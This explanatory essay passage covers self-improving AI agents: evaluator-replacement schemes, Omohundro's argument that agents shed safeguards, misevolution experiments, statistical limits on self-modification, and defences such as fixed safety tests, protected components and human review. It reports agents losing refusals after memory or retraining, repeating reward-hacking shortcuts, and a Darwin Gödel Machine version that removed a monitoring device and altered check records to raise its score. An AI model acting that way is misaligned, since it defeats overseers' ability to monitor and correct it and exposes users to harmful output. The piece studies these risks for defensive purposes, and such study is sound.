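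El and colleagues asked when automated design pays for itself. Suppose an existing agent costs 1 cent per question and gets 50% right, so each correct answer costs 2 cents. A newly designed agent costs 1.1 cents per question and gets 60% right, so each correct answer costs about 1.83 cents. If the design process cost $30, the new agent would have to handle 30,000 questions before the savings covered it. If the new agent cost 1.2 cents per question, it would never recover the design cost, because each correct answer would still cost 2 cents.

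In their experiments, the new agents broke even after about 15,000 questions on two of the four question sets, and only when the model was given just the starting designs. In every other case they never broke even, because they cost too much to run for the accuracy they added. The calculation counts a wrong answer only as a wasted attempt. Where wrong answers do real damage, a more accurate agent may be worth its cost after far fewer questions.

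### Improving the evaluator as well

A search can only select for what its test measures. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore improves the evaluator along with the agent. If agents could choose their own evaluator, they would score best with a lenient one, so the system restricts when the evaluator can change and on what grounds.

The system divides the search into periods. During each period, one AI evaluator stays fixed and scores all the agents, while the search develops possible replacements for it. At the end of the period, a replacement takes over only if it does better than the current evaluator on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as software changes that maintainers accepted or rejected. If the evaluator is replaced, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one, because scores from different evaluators aren't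 comparable.

The check has a margin of error. If each evaluator's measured score is within 3 points of its true score, a new evaluator can be at most 6 points worse than the one it replaces. Deleting scores also means that some agents must be scored again, so the periods get longer to limit this. If each period doubles the total number of evaluations so far, re-scoring takes at most twice as many evaluations as the search itself.

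Iacob and colleagues tested the system on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the share of new tasks solved when the model used a little, a moderate amount or a lot of reasoning. The middle row shows the results for a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

| Program around the model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
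| Self-improved, fixed evaluator | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Self-improved, changing evaluator | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Rewriting the surrounding program helps most where the model is weak. The changing evaluator helped at every level of reasoning, and with low reasoning it made the model nearly as good as the standard program did with high reasoning. But its advantage over the standard program shrank from 13.3 points to 2.7 as the model reasoned more, and Robeyns and colleagues saw something similar with their reasoning model.

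The system can also work where no benchmark exists. An AI panel accepted 40.5% of the papers written by its improved agents, compared with 21.8% for the baseline. This is weaker evidence than the coding results, since the panel may share the preferences of the AI reviewer that guided the search. Iacob and colleagues reduced one such bias by collecting machine-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with human and machine work.

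Another experiment changed the tasks instead of the judge. The agents designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and then had to design them for jumping, which the search had never tested. When obstacles were added to the walking task during the search, all five runs led to a robot that jumped, compared with three of five when the task stayed the same. Adding obstacles used about 11% more computation. Five runs is a small number, but the result suggests that varied practice made the agents more flexible.

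*The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge article about the project, describes the work as preliminary and says that the standard keeps rising as the agents improve. That is true of the evaluators, but the examples used to decide which evaluator is better don't change. If those examples leave out something important, such as security, the evaluators may continue to miss it even as they improve.

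### Whether safeguards look like waste

A self-improving agent could remove the parts that keep it safe because they don't raise its score. Stephen Omohundro gave a general reason to expect this in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that a system with almost any goal will try to use its resources efficiently, because it can put whatever it saves towards the goal. It should therefore shift resources between its parts until no further shift would help. A part will shrink or disappear if its resources would contribute more elsewhere.

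Idle parts can be worth keeping in an agent, just as spare capacity can be in a firm. An agent that expects surprises therefore has reason to keep backups, checks and alternative methods. Omohundro's own rule supports this, as long as the agent includes rare events when it estimates the benefits.

Agents that improve by testing themselves usually don't estimate the risk of rare events. Suppose a safety check lowers an agent's performance by 2% but prevents a disaster that would otherwise happen once in 10,000 tasks and destroy the value of 1,000 tasks. Without the check, the expected loss from the disaster is 10% of performance, five times the loss from the check. But a test of 200 tasks has only a 2% chance of including such a disaster, so the version without the check scores higher 98% of the time.

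Robeyns and colleagues based half of an agent's score on its benchmark results, a quarter on low cost and a quarter on speed, with limits of $10 and 300 seconds per problem. Under this formula, a check that adds 40 cents and 12 seconds to each problem lowers the score by as much as losing 4 points on the benchmark. A version that drops the check therefore scores higher unless its benchmark results fall by more than 4 points. The agent could also modify its overseer, a second model that monitored it for bad behaviour and could stop it.

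Even an agent that foresees every danger has a reason to keep only the safeguards that protect its own goal, such as a backup of its work. A rule that it must refuse certain requests, or let a person shut it down, may hinder that goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves a related result that an agent has no incentive to change its goal if it judges the future by its present goal and understands how a change to itself would affect its later actions. Safety would then last if it were part of the goal from the start, but the theorem doesn't protect anything the designer left out.

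### Safeguards lost in experiments

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how agents' safety changes when they improve themselves by retraining their model, building up a memory, making tools, or reorganising how they work.

The paper's clearest result comes from a test of memory. A coding agent worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. It then received requests for harmful code, with and without those notes.

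| | Without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced successful harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In the remaining 25% of cases with notes, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Both tests used the same language model, so the agent had not lost its ability to refuse. Notes about solving coding problems apparently made it treat harmful requests as more problems to solve. The comparison doesn't show whether any long set of coding advice, including advice written by people, would have the same effect.

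Retraining had a similar effect. All the models that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after training on tasks the models had generated themselves, and the decline was gradual in the runs tracked over time. Before training, one computer-using agent avoided phishing websites and refused harmful instructions, but afterwards it did neither.

The researchers also wrote 40 histories in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback. In one, a customer-service agent had learned that refunds please customers, and it began offering them to people who hadn't asked. Leading models repeated the shortcut in more than 60% of cases. The researchers chose these histories to be tempting, so the figure shows that agents can learn such habits but is weak evidence of how often they would.

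Agents that made their own tools produced and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases. When they looked for tools online, they failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time.

The safeguards weakened as a side effect of getting better at something else, and nothing in the process rewarded keeping them. Omohundro's argument predicts that an agent will remove a safeguard because it has worked out that the safeguard is inefficient, and none of this shows an agent doing that. Version 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer, since it removed a monitoring device and scored higher as a result. Losing safeguards through neglect may be the more pressing problem for developers, because it doesn't require an agent that plans ahead.

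### A limit on how much the agent can change

When an agent modifies itself, a change that raises its score now can also make its future learning unreliable. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this the utility-learning tension.

The argument uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of prediction rules is. It is the largest number of examples that the rules can fit whatever the labels are. For instance, suppose each rule labels points on a number line by the sign of a polynomial. A linear polynomial changes sign at most once, so it can fit any labels on two points but not on three. A cubic changes sign up to three times, so it can fit any labels on four. If a set of rules can fit any labels on the data, a good fit is not evidence that the chosen rule will predict new examples correctly.

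An agent that keeps adding powers to its polynomial will fit its data better each time, so every step looks like progress. Wang and colleagues prove that the agent can learn reliably from a limited number of examples, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach through such changes has finite VC dimension.

They propose two conditions for accepting a change. The new version must stay within a collection of rules whose VC dimension is at most K, which the designer fixes in advance. It must also reduce the error on separate test data by at least 2ε + τ. Here τ is the real improvement that the designer wants, and ε allows for chance in measuring each version. It is roughly

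ε = √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of test examples and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. Every accepted change then brings a real improvement of at least τ. If the error starts at 30%, the lowest possible is 10% and τ is one point, the agent can make at most 20 changes.

The guarantee requires a lot of test data. With K = 10 and δ = 5%, and ignoring a constant in the formula, 10,000 test examples give an ε of 3.6 points, so a change must improve the score by more than 7 points. With the 200 tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for their best versions, a change would have to improve the score by more than 51 points, and almost no useful change would do that.

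The theorem is also about the worst case, so it doesn't show that an agent which exceeds the limit will stop learning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than such theory predicts. Their proof that an agent will exceed every limit assumes that it gets a bonus for flexibility itself. An agent running on a real computer has finite memory, so its VC dimension is never infinite. The practical danger is that an agent becomes too flexible to test with the available data.

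*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety training. Corrections from people are also data that an agent must learn from. If an agent changes itself in ways that make it worse at generalising from a few examples, corrections may stop working even if it still behaves well.

### Variety makes behaviour harder to predict

Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman described a conflict at the centre of this approach in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI: Tensions Between Control and Creativity* (2020). A search that keeps producing new kinds of solution is valuable because it finds solutions its designers didn't think of. For the same reason, the designers can't fully predict those solutions or prepare tests for them. Restricting the search to familiar designs makes it safer but removes much of its purpose.

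Keeping an archive also gives people more versions to check than keeping only the best one. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced about 41 working agents in 80 rounds, and any of them could become the ancestor of the final agent. A fault that doesn't affect the score can spread to a whole branch of descendants before anyone notices.

Variety can also help with safety. If one branch loses a safeguard, the archive may contain an earlier version that still has it. Clune, who also helped design the Darwin Gödel Machine, argues in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that open-ended search can look for an AI system's weaknesses so that developers can fix them. He recently co-founded a company that works on self-improving AI, so he has an interest in this view, but the exploiters in AlphaStar's league searched for weaknesses in much the same way.

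### Tests, protected parts and human review

The simplest defence is to add a fixed safety test that every version must pass before it enters the archive. Suppose the test consists of 200 harmful requests, and a version must refuse them all. A version that would comply with 2% of such requests has a 1.8% chance of passing. But if a search produces 41 such versions and their failures are independent, there is a 52% chance that at least one will pass. Related versions tend to fail on the same requests, which lowers that chance. However, the search can raise it by adapting to the test. Using new requests each time makes this harder, but someone has to write them and check the answers.

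Another defence is to prevent the agent from changing some components. Zhang and colleagues' agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents, and Iacob and colleagues did not let theirs change the code that runs the tests and records scores. Wang and colleagues' guarantee depends on this kind of protection, because an agent that can edit its own acceptance rule has an incentive to weaken it. But a fixed component can't improve, and Zhang and colleagues say their fixed search rule may be limiting the system.

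The records that the checking program reads need protection as well as the program itself, because version 114 changed the records without touching the program. Shared code creates a similar weakness. In Iacob and colleagues' DeepSWE run, 83% of accepted code changes affected code that the coding agent and its reviewer both used. They present this as an advantage, since one change can improve both. But a harmful change to shared code could also make the agent worse and the reviewer less likely to notice, which would be a common-mode failure. Giving the reviewer separate code would remove that risk, but it would also remove most of the benefit of improving both with one change.

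People can catch what the tests miss, as they did with version 114. Human review is affordable at the scale of the Darwin Gödel Machine. If a programmer spent an hour on each of the 41 working versions at $100 an hour, the review would cost $4,100, or about 19% of the $22,000 run. Reviewing 10,000 versions at that rate would cost a million dollars and take one person about five years. Review may also get slower, because Zhang and colleagues expect that repeated self-modification could make the code harder to understand.

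A developer can save most of that effort by reviewing only the version to be released and the changes that led to it. Version 114, for example, came from just two changes. But the other versions will already have run without review, so this works only if they all ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can affect. Zhang and colleagues used a sandbox and set a time limit on each run.
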